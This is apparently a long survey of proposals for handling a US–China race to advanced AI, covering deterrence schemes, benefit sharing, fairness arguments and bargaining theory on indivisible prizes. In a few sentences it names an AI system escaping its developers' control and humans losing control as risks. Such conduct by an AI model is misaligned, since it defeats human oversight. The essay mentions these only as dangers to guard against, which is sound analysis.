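A state can also reduce the harm from losing an AI race through its own preparations, without having to trust the winner. Mazarr bases his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, on the view that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and reach some fields well before others. He therefore does not expect a single moment when one country gains control over all the rest. He is more worried about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or an AI system escaping its developers' control.

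Under this proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They would support the promise with greater openness and cooperate against threats both fear. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI abroad and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing the rest of society for attacks, accidents and breakdowns.

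Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could gain by attacking. Mazarr's proposal therefore favors protecting AI facilities, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave them exposed because fortifying them could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar plan, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is for the country to be able to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it. A RAND report also suggests that if damaging AI incidents become common, companies and countries that cope with them well could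 gain on their competitors.

Both plans work only if a country can survive coming second, which supporters of MAIM deny. Mazarr accepts that his analysis could change if a single decisive threshold appeared. Another problem with his plan is that two countries investing heavily to avoid falling behind may each think the other is racing to get ahead. Even a well-protected country still has little influence over how carefully its rival develops AI.

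### What rewards can and cannot do

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive strike on AI development into three types. A state can "protect and preempt" by making its facilities hard to damage or weakening the attacker first. It can "threaten and respond" by promising retaliation. Or it can "reassure and reward" by making peace more attractive.

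Protection doesn't depend on promises about the future, but a state pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Threats may be cheaper, especially for a country that already has powerful armed forces. They are less useful against minor or secret attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may not think the damage is worth a war.

Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout depend mainly on protection, and Mazarr adds reassurance. A verified moratorium reassures each side by showing it that the other is holding back. MAIM relies on threats and deliberately omits protection. In Mueller's scheme, the sabotage that MAIM threatens itself counts as an attack to avert.

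Mueller treats rewards such as benefit sharing as inseparable from deterrence, because a state deciding whether to attack compares war with what it expects from peace. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because it was desperate about its position. Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race. They would have no reason to attack American leadership in AI if they welcomed it, but Mueller considers that an ambitious hope for now. He thinks the United States may find rewards more useful with other countries than with China, at least in the near term.

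Rewards could include joint development or technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. Openness about AI programs could also help, as could deliberately leaving American facilities vulnerable. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Chinese leaders if they thought America's allies would restrain the United States.

The first of Mueller's three cautions is that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they believe actions over words. A country that races hard will struggle to appear harmless, and even one that holds back should not expect to be trusted quickly. This is a problem for a leading country that spends years trying to get ahead and offers to share the gains only when it is about to win.

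Mueller's second caution is that a state can reassure its rivals by leaving itself open to punishment only if they believe they could hurt it enough to influence its behavior. His third is that promises of reward can also lack credibility, because governments abandon peace agreements, cut off trade and change their intentions. He concludes that rewards work best when benefits are "ongoing but conditional on good behavior" and the agreement leaves as little incentive as possible to break it. On this view, a single payment after the race is a weak reward, and a permanent, unconditional claim on a rival's profits is not much better, since the recipient keeps the claim however it behaves.

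Mueller expects any realistic strategy to combine the three approaches, but some of their elements conflict. A state cannot make its AI facilities as secure as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack. But better methods of identifying attackers threaten only those who attack, and spare capacity gives a country little offensive power.

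Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then try to make better use of the technology. In that case, American threats could do more harm than good, and China would care more about access to the results than about compensation for losing the race.

### Combining threats and rewards

In the earlier example of two equal rivals, the loser received 35 of the winner's 100 whether or not it had raced. Suppose instead that the loser gets the 35 only if it was careful. Mutual care is still worth 55 to each side, but racing against a careful rival is now worth 43.7 instead of 53.1. Even if racing carried no danger, it would be worth only 48.5. A conditional share can therefore discourage racing even when the rivals disagree about how dangerous it is.

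Using shared gains to deter racing assumes that a developer willing to break an agreement by racing would still pay the other side if it won. If it kept everything, racing alone would be worth 65.7, the same as with no sharing. A promised share cannot deter such a developer, because it expects to win and owe the money. The other side has to be able to stop it before it wins. If the developer would lose 30 from sabotage, racing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of sabotage is above 36 percent.

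The threat of sabotage deters cheating only if careful developers are less likely to be sabotaged than cheats. Suppose a careful developer still faces a 20 percent chance of sabotage, because its rival misreads the evidence or wants an advantage. A cheat's chance of being sabotaged must then be above 56 percent to deter cheating. A government that expected an attack either way would have no reason to hold back. Rewards can also help here. Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its program as by having a rival sabotage it, but that would no longer be true if states that stopped received a valuable share of the gains from AI and states that cheated did not.

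Preventing a race does not always require both threats and rewards. If two states believe that a race would probably destroy them and can see each other holding back, neither needs a payment. Combining threats with rewards is more useful when one state thinks it could win safely, or when inspections can reveal a violation but the states have not agreed how to respond.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine the approaches. In its recommended policy, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

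In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that each country would declare its computing infrastructure, and the whole world would temporarily stop training new models. When training resumed, the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. The American government would also pay its citizens a dividend as unemployment rose.

The threat in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls a version of MAIM. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted messages telling them to continue. Each country could disable the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own. This threat should be more credible than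 MAIM's because the agreement itself gives each country the means to carry it out.

Some of Plan A's rewards are harder to withdraw than others. A country that cheated could lose its computing power but would keep every algorithm that others had published. A government might therefore join, learn what it could and then start a secret project. A defender of the plan, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimated that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

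Forethought worries most that the deal could break down after countries have accumulated large stocks of chips. They could then develop AI much faster than if they had never paused. This would make little difference if an ordinary race were almost certain to end in extinction, but if the risk were only 10 percent, a failed agreement could raise it considerably. Countries' threat to each other's computing power is supposed to prevent this, so the plan's safety depends on that threat still working when relations are at their worst.

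*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises the political objection that Plan A covers monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions together. The United States and China would each have an effective veto, because either could shut down the other's AI. They would still need a way to agree on when training should resume, how fast it should go and what to do about a suspected violation that neither could prove.

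## The case that sharing is owed as a matter of fairness

Threats, inspections and rewards all concern states that could race, sabotage or attack. Most people live in countries that could do none of these things, but some philosophers argue that these people still have a claim on AI's gains.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument under drapes while they worked and kept the design secret for more than three generations. Forceps became common only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts the family with Volvo, which let other carmakers copy the modern seat belt for free after its engineer invented it in 1959.

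The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, though they had nothing to fear from the women the forceps could have saved. If sharing matters only because it keeps the peace, they had no reason to publish, yet most people would say they did wrong. Suppose a company or state has won the AI race and is safe because nobody can catch up with it or attack it. Under the stability argument, it has no reason to share, since there is no race or war left to prevent. If it still owes something, the reason must be fairness or some other moral duty.

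Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh think it would still owe something. They argue that everyone has a claim to material benefits from a technology as important as advanced AI may become, meaning goods and services that people actually receive rather than a chance to buy them. They treat power sharing, meaning any right to help govern the technology, as a separate matter.

### What developers take from others

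AI developers depend on mathematics that goes back to Leibniz and Boole, on publicly funded research, and on enormous amounts of data that other people produced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge, and argue that science is a joint practice in which those who draw on shared knowledge should also contribute. Publishing the details of a dangerous system might be unwise, but its developer could contribute in other ways, such as by providing useful services or paying for education and health. They also think developers owe something to living people, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, whose wages and public services may not fairly match what they contributed.

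The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people can put others in their debt just by providing a benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He argued that someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

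That may show that developers owe something, but not that they owe it to everyone. A small child or a fisherman on a remote island has contributed little to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. This is a reason to be generous in doubtful cases, but it does not show that developers owe anything to people who clearly contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a claim that covers everyone may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's natural resources.

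Catholic teaching has a similar premise, the "universal destination of goods", which holds that God intended the earth's goods for everyone. The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo AI Wealth Must Be Universally Shared* quotes a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV extends the doctrine to knowledge and technology. He objects when a few people hold these and others have no adequate way to share in them.

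It is easier to defend the more limited conclusion that the United States is not the only country with a legitimate claim to the leading AI companies' profits, even though it may be able to tax most of those profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that an AI company's value may depend on workers, users, data and infrastructure in many countries.

### What developers impose on others

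In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) proposed a common good principle, under which anyone who builds superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely held ethical ideals. A company could follow the principle and still reward its investors, for example by keeping its profits up to a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distributing anything above that to everyone.

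One reason for the principle is that everyone shares the danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers are putting her life at risk without her consent, and fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if all goes well. Nobody could compensate her after a fatal disaster, so the compensation has to be for the risk itself.

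On this argument, how much developers owe might depend on how much risk they impose. Suppose that people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death in return for $1,000. At the same rate, a 1 percent chance would require $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for eight billion people, which is about as much as the world produced in 2017. A careful developer would owe less than a reckless one, so developers who expected to pay would have a reason not to rush. But Bostrom and colleagues caution that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without rewarding them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

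A winner that is safe from attack would still owe this debt, because it exposed everyone to danger on the way to winning. Another argument from Bostrom and colleagues treats sharing as insurance. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, and an extra dollar is usually worth less to people the richer they are, so most people would do well to agree now that the winner will share. Once the race is over, the winner no longer needs insurance. It may have a duty to share if it promised to, but without a promise it has no such duty under this argument.

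### Luck and dependence

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they happen to be born, and argue that the fortunate should help correct this. Access to steam power and electricity did much to determine which countries became rich, and access to AI may do the same. This argument does not depend on who built AI or who caused poverty. However, it gives people born in poor countries the strongest claims, whereas the argument from risk applies to rich and poor alike.

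Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing and describe two of them as altruistic. The first of these is economic growth in poorer countries. They note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that, at the current rate of progress, about 590 million still will in 2030. AI could help, but it could also automate the labor-intensive work in which many poorer countries now have an advantage.

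The second motive is technological self-determination, a country's control over the technology it uses. A country that relies on foreign AI for essential services may have to make political concessions to keep it, much as countries have done for oil. Money alone would not solve this problem, because a government could receive a large payment every year and still have no influence over the AI systems in its hospitals.

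Sharing can even make the dependence worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider might forbid recipients to develop competing models, require them to use its cloud services, or withdraw its help once they rely on it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see a precedent in global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but have usually not got access to the resulting products. They think concern for global justice "barely influences decision-making" about AI.

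Self-determination also conflicts with using sharing as a reward for good behavior. O'Keefe advised against giving countries chips or model weights that they could keep after leaving an agreement, but those are the most valuable things to receive for a country that wants to be independent.

### Limits on the duty

Nozick would reject most of these claims. In his view, people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from someone who was entitled to it, however little others have. He gave the example of a medical researcher who invents a treatment and will sell it only on his own terms. The researcher does not make the sick worse off than they would have been without him, so he does them no injustice. By the same reasoning, a perfectly safe winner could keep everything it had fairly earned, and a government that taxed it to help foreigners would violate its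 rights.

This still allows a company to sign the Windfall Clause voluntarily, and it leaves in place a duty to compensate people for wrongs, which might include taking their data without permission. The argument from risk is probably the hardest for Nozick's followers to dismiss, because he accepted that people may have to pay compensation for dangers they impose on others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that exclusive ownership restricts everyone else, and that a libertarian has to explain how one party's invention can oblige the rest of the world to accept that restriction. They agree that inventors may deserve more than others, but deny that inventors may keep all the benefits.

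The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe each other a fair distribution of wealth only when they live under the same sovereign state, which imposes laws on them in their own name. In his view, they owe outsiders only basic humanitarian help, such as protection from starvation and preventable disease. If Nagel is right, the American government might owe its own citizens a fair share of the gains from AI, but it would owe foreigners much less.

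Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that trade rules and other global institutions already have enough power over people's lives for principles of justice to apply to them. Nagel thought that such institutions were bargains between states and lacked the kind of authority a government has over its citizens. But the winner of an AI race could impose its will on everyone if it had a decisive strategic advantage. If it began to make laws for the whole world, it would be much closer to the kind of sovereign that Nagel thought owed people justice.

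Others hold that people are owed enough, but not an equal share. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view, known as sufficientarianism, in 1987. John Rawls took a similar position on relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that well-off societies have a duty to help struggling ones only until those societies can support just institutions of their own. On these views, a safe winner must bring everyone up to a minimum but may keep the rest, however unequal the result.

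The cost depends on how high the minimum is. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $900 billion a year, or roughly 1.1 percent of world output in 2017. Giving everyone $40,000 a year, as Bostrom and colleagues imagine, would cost more than 300 times as much. The world economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size before 5 percent of its output could pay for that. But they argue that in a world that rich, it would matter most that the winner gave something. If 0.1 percent of the winner's income could give everyone an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1 percent would matter far more than going from 0.1 to 10 percent.

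The minimum might also rise over time. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that claims based on human rights end once people's basic needs are met, but they suggest that better technology can change what counts as a basic need. If AI made much better medical care cheap, today's standard of care might no longer meet people's basic needs.

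### Whether a just arrangement would last longer

Fairness might also make an agreement more stable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished an arrangement that people accept as just from a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only as long as the balance of power makes it in their interest to do so. He gave the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither was strong enough to impose its faith. He thought people who accept an arrangement as just will keep to it even if they become strong enough to break it.

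A deal between AI rivals could easily be a modus vivendi, since the race might destroy the balance of power that led them to make it. A winner that had agreed to share only for its own safety could stop once it was safe, but believing that it owed the money would give a winner a reason to continue. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, each had to be at least 85 percent sure that a winner would pay before sharing could prevent a race. If both sincerely believed that sharing was fair, that could help them reach that level of trust.

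But a government that intends to keep everything also has an incentive to say it believes in fairness. A record of sharing with countries that could not threaten it would be more convincing evidence. If the United States had shared generously with such countries for years, China would have somewhat more reason to expect the same treatment after losing the race. Even this evidence would be inconclusive, because the United States might have wanted those countries as allies, or might be generous only to countries it does not fear.

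Basu (2021) argues in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that Rawls underestimated what self-interest can do. She uses game-theoretic models of democracy in which people obey the rules because they expect to do better that way in the long run, and defend their opponents' rights because they may need the same protection later. A governing party then has reason to give up power when it loses an election, because too many citizens would resist if it refused. An arrangement based on self-interest can therefore survive a change in who holds power.

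Basu's argument is less reassuring when applied to states. Citizens in a democracy compete for power under rules they have already accepted, and a government can punish small groups that break those rules. Two states that sign a treaty have no government above them, and their relative power can change for reasons the treaty does not control. Other countries might try to punish a winner that stopped sharing, but they could not do so if the winner were invulnerable.

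Rawls did think that a modus vivendi could develop into something better if its institutions worked well for long enough that people came to trust each other and value the arrangement for its own sake. This is a reason to start sharing long before anyone wins, but an AI race might end before that trust had time to grow. Rawls was also cautious about which countries could reach a lasting peace of this kind. As *Democratic peace* (2015) explains, he expected it in a world of liberal and "decent" peoples, and drew on the thesis that democracies are less likely to fight each other. That thesis offers little reassurance about the United States and China.

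Fairness can stabilize an agreement only if the parties also agree on what is fair. An American government influenced by Nozick might see compulsory payments as theft, while a poorer country might see a guaranteed income as an inadequate substitute for control over its own technology. They might most easily agree that nobody should be left destitute. But a promise to relieve poverty would do little to reassure a rival great power, and on Rawls's view that power's ability to threaten others would not give it a just claim to more.

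## Whether the advantages of advanced AI can be divided

A share of the income from AI may do little to calm a rival great power if what it most wants can't be shared. Two countries can split money, divide access to a model by the hour or by the task, and both use a new medicine, since one country's use of the design doesn't prevent the other's. But they can't both dominate each other militarily, and only one can be the first to build AGI. Control over the systems that today's AI will help create also seems to belong to whoever trains them. Prestige is hard to share because much of its value comes from others not having it.

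### Gains relative to a rival

Even money is hard to divide when states care about who gets more. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) criticized scholars who assumed that states look only at their own gains. In his account, a state's satisfaction with a deal is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. k is higher when the partner is an enemy than when it is an ally.

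Suppose that A and B would each get 30 without a deal, and that a deal would give A 60 and B 40. Both would be richer, but if B subtracts k times A's lead from its own gain, it would value the deal at 40 − 20k and refuse it if k were above 0.5. B would accept a deal that gave each side 50, however large k was. Concern about relative gains can therefore block unequal deals that would make both sides richer. This is a problem for AI because a leader that expects to win has little reason to offer an equal deal.

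Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but he found that they matter much less when there are more. Two states that cooperate may gain unequally, but both gain on the states that stay out. The contest over AI is close to the two-state case, since only China is close to the United States in AI. In Robert Powell's model from the same period, a state has reason to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could turn it into a military advantage and use it, and much less reason if war would be too destructive to be worthwhile for either side.

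Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell had left out other reasons for minding a rival's gains. A government that did not fear invasion might still fear economic pressure from a much richer rival. But Powell's condition is useful here. If nuclear weapons would still protect China after the United States had built AGI, Chinese leaders could more easily accept a smaller share of the proceeds than if the United States might soon be rich enough to buy the means to defeat them.

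### Payments and lotteries

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since whoever gets the prize can pay the other side or make a concession on another issue. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

If two sides can't find a suitable payment, they can draw lots or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. Taking turns is less practical for some prizes. A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thinks nobody considered having the two candidates alternate, which was possible in principle but would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain. When compromise fails, he suspects the cause is usually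 domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize. Rulers traded territory more easily before nationalism made their subjects care who governed it.

Side payments could make up for some of AI's indivisible advantages. A country might accept reaching AGI second in return for cheap access, trade concessions or a settlement of an unrelated dispute. Taking turns looks much less promising if leadership brings a decisive advantage, since the country that went first would never have to give up its turn. Side payments have a similar weakness, because a country that dominated the world could take back what it had given.

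### Why the loser of a fair lottery would fight

Powell's later work on war centers on that weakness. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Even when one side must get everything, there is always an agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but they lack a way to bind themselves to it.

Suppose that A and B want a prize worth 100 that they can't split. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, but fighting would do 10 worth of damage to both the winner and the loser, so it is worth 40 to each on average. A coin toss would give them the same chances without the damage, so it is worth 50 to each on average.

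After the coin toss, however, the loser gets nothing if it accepts the result. The toss has not changed the balance of forces, so fighting is still worth 40 to the loser, and it would rather fight. Both sides can foresee that the toss would lead to war, so it is worth only 40 to each, the same as fighting in the first place.

Powell states the point more generally. If A would win a war with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both sides do better with the lottery whenever d is above zero. In the example, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties to a contract dispute the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway.

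The same reasoning covers two cases that had seemed to leave no room for a deal. A leader who likes gambling may reject a guaranteed half of the prize, but he should still prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, because the lottery avoids the war's damage. When attacking first brings a large advantage, a lottery with the same odds as war would also be better for both sides than fighting. Powell concludes that Fearon's three explanations for war reduce to two: private information and commitment problems.

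A lottery could hold if something made the loser unwilling to fight. In the example, the loser would accept the result if its chance of winning a war fell below 10 percent, because the expected gain would no longer cover the cost. An agreement might therefore require the loser to dismantle its forces, but the loser would have a strong reason to fight before doing so. The winner could instead compensate the loser. If the winner of the toss pays the loser 45 and keeps 55, the loser does better by accepting than by fighting, provided it trusts the winner to pay.

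Even if rivals believe that only one of them can control superintelligence, a race is not necessarily the best either side can do. A race leaves the winner partly to chance and causes losses that drawing lots could avoid, so they might do better to draw lots for the right to build it. No government is likely to propose this, and the country that lost the draw could secretly restart its program.

### How people come to see a prize as indivisible

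Some prizes are hard to divide because of what people believe about them. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, studies disputes over holy places such as the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, in Jerusalem and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. In *holy places*, a summary of his research, he says such sites are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. They may fear that a rival group's rituals would defile the place, so giving each group half would satisfy neither. He finds that coexistence is possible only at small folk sites, where it matters least.

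Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, puts more weight on how leaders talk, and argues that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim during negotiations. Leaders choose their justifications to gain an advantage, but those justifications can later constrain them. In *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, she explains that some rhetoric leaves each side unable to recognize the other's demands as legitimate, and the two then enter negotiations with claims that can't both be met. Her cases include Jerusalem, Northern Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir.

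Powell would accept that states may bargain harder over such places, but he denies that this explains why they fight, since a lottery would still be better for both sides than war. His argument assumes that each side cares only about its chances of getting the prize and its losses from fighting. Someone who thinks it is sacrilege to gamble for a holy site also objects to the lottery itself, and so will not accept it as a less destructive substitute for war.

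American talk about AI has some of the features Goddard describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Such language can benefit those who use it. OpenAI, for example, has argued that some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would hurt America's prospects against China.

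"Race" is also an odd description of most technological competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. If AI makes two countries richer, both have succeeded, but once their leaders have promised to win, an agreement to share can look like a defeat. Talk of a race may even be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces one gives its rival a reason to join.

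There is no direct evidence that this rhetoric has made a deal harder, and the comparison with holy places can be taken too far. People have been attached to Jerusalem for thousands of years, while few voters had heard of AGI a decade ago. Governments can abandon even old claims. Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* gives the example of Gaza, which successive Israeli governments had proclaimed since 1972 to be eternally united with Israel. Israel still dismantled its settlements there in 2005.

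Sosis thinks sacred land is easier to divide than a shrine or a relic because believers' idea of it is abstract and may look little like the land on the map, so they can give up some of the ground and keep the idea whole. "Winning" in AI is at least as vague. The United States could claim to have won by building the most capable system, and China by putting AI to the widest use. But Sosis also cites the political scientist Monica Toft, who warned that there is no good reason to think something people have made indivisible is easier to divide than something naturally indivisible. Leaders would probably find it easier to avoid promising total victory now than to retract the promise later.

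### Whether anyone could win everything

This matters less if AI offers no all-or-nothing prize. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will probably not enable any country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon's argument starts from North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had an ally. Today its weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and America, despite its enormous military and economic superiority, has not even been able to make the Kim regime stop developing them. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He sees conflicts between nuclear powers as more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater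 risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

AGI could undo this only if it let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block almost all of them in flight. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in large lakes.

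A perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve, and it would not be enough. Fearon observes that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Worries about American missile defenses seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

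He concedes that AI could help a country seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that states fearing for their nuclear deterrents might start a costly and dangerous arms race to restore them. An AI system that could control people's minds would defeat all of his countermeasures, but he considers this fanciful. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological weapons or spread distrust.

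Taiwan is a troubling exception because the parties already seem to see it as indivisible. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes Goddard listing it with Jerusalem and Kashmir. So even if AI can't give anyone world domination, it might affect who gets Taiwan, which the two leading powers would find very hard to share.

Others expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to rise in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with or interrupt a gradual rise, and the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon disputes the second condition.

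Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being first would matter much less than being far ahead. A large lead may be hard to get, because a country that is behind can steal or distill the leader's model, or sabotage its data centers. An intelligence recursion might still turn a small lead into a large one, but they reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would gain the advantage.

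Fearon's argument is the stronger one for the next few years, since the submarines and missiles he relies on already exist and the systems that might defeat them do not. It is weaker if the lead lasts longer. He expects a threatened state to find new countermeasures, but it might not find them in time if its rival could do decades of research in a year. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, so a winner that had to leave China alone might still be able to dominate much of the world.

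Even if Fearon is right, a race could still happen, because his argument can help to prevent one only if governments accept it. Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States was about to become safe from nuclear retaliation, they might attack to prevent it, even if the American project would have failed.

### What rivals would need to share

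If advanced AI would not let a state dominate a nuclear power, sharing income and access may be enough. The loser of the race would keep its independence whatever the winner did, and the remaining stakes would mostly be wealth, medicine and technology, which the two could divide. Powell's reason for states to worry about a rival's larger gains would also be weaker.

If dominance is possible, money alone is a poor substitute for security. Suppose that a state could get 40 by fighting now, and that its rival promises it 45 for waiting. If the rival became dominant, it could stop paying, and the state would get nothing. If the chance of this is above about 11 percent, waiting is worth less than fighting. A government could therefore reject the offer even if it saw only a modest chance that Aschenbrenner is right.

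Sharing control would address this fear directly. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence, in which the rivals would decide together how to develop and use it. If each had a veto, neither could use the system against the other. The rivals would not be dividing the prize of domination, because each would give up its chance to dominate in return for not being dominated.

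The appeal of joint control depends on what a state wants. Suppose a state values dominating its rival at 20 and being dominated at −100. A race with even odds is worth −40 to it, and joint control, which rules out both outcomes, is worth 0. It should accept joint control as long as delays and disputes reduce that value by less than 40. But a state that valued dominating at 100 and being dominated at −20 would expect 40 from the race and would refuse. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, so joint control looks better in their analysis than it would to an ambitious ruler.

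Control over an AI project could be split into parts held by different parties. Breger (2021) describes how negotiators could divide sovereignty over the Temple Mount into "baskets": administering the site, controlling access, regulating prayer, providing security and settling disputes. Similarly, one country might host an AI project's data centers while another guarded the model weights, with both having to approve each new training run and a neutral panel deciding who could use the results. Breger adds that many Jews and Arabs would still rather be able to say "It's ours!", and governments that had promised to win the AI race might feel the same.

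Joint control also has practical drawbacks. Partners with vetoes can block urgent safety measures as easily as dangerous experiments. As under Plan A, a government could learn what it needed and then start its own project. A single project might also become the prize the partners were trying to abolish, since whoever seized its data centers and model weights could gain an advantage over everyone else at once. Vetoes also protect only the partners who hold them. The United States and China could agree never to use superintelligence against each other and still use it together against everyone else.

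## Whether a winner would keep its promise

Under an agreement to share the gains after an AI race, the laggard would have to hold back while it could still fight, and by the time its share was due it might be too weak to insist on it. Suppose the laggard could get 25 of a prize worth 100 by fighting now. The leader offers it 30 to wait, but if the leader becomes dominant and breaks that promise, the laggard will get only 5. If the laggard thinks the leader will keep the promise with probability q, waiting is worth 30q + 5(1 − q), so it does better by waiting only if q is above 80 percent.

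The laggard needs less trust to accept a larger promise. If the leader offers 60, the laggard does better by waiting once q reaches about 36 percent. But a winner that broke this promise and left the loser with 5 would keep an extra 55, compared with 25 if it had promised 30, and a laggard that understood this would trust the larger promise less. A large offer also doesn't show good faith, because a leader that never meant to keep its promise could offer 60 as easily as 30.

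### Why shifts in power cause wars

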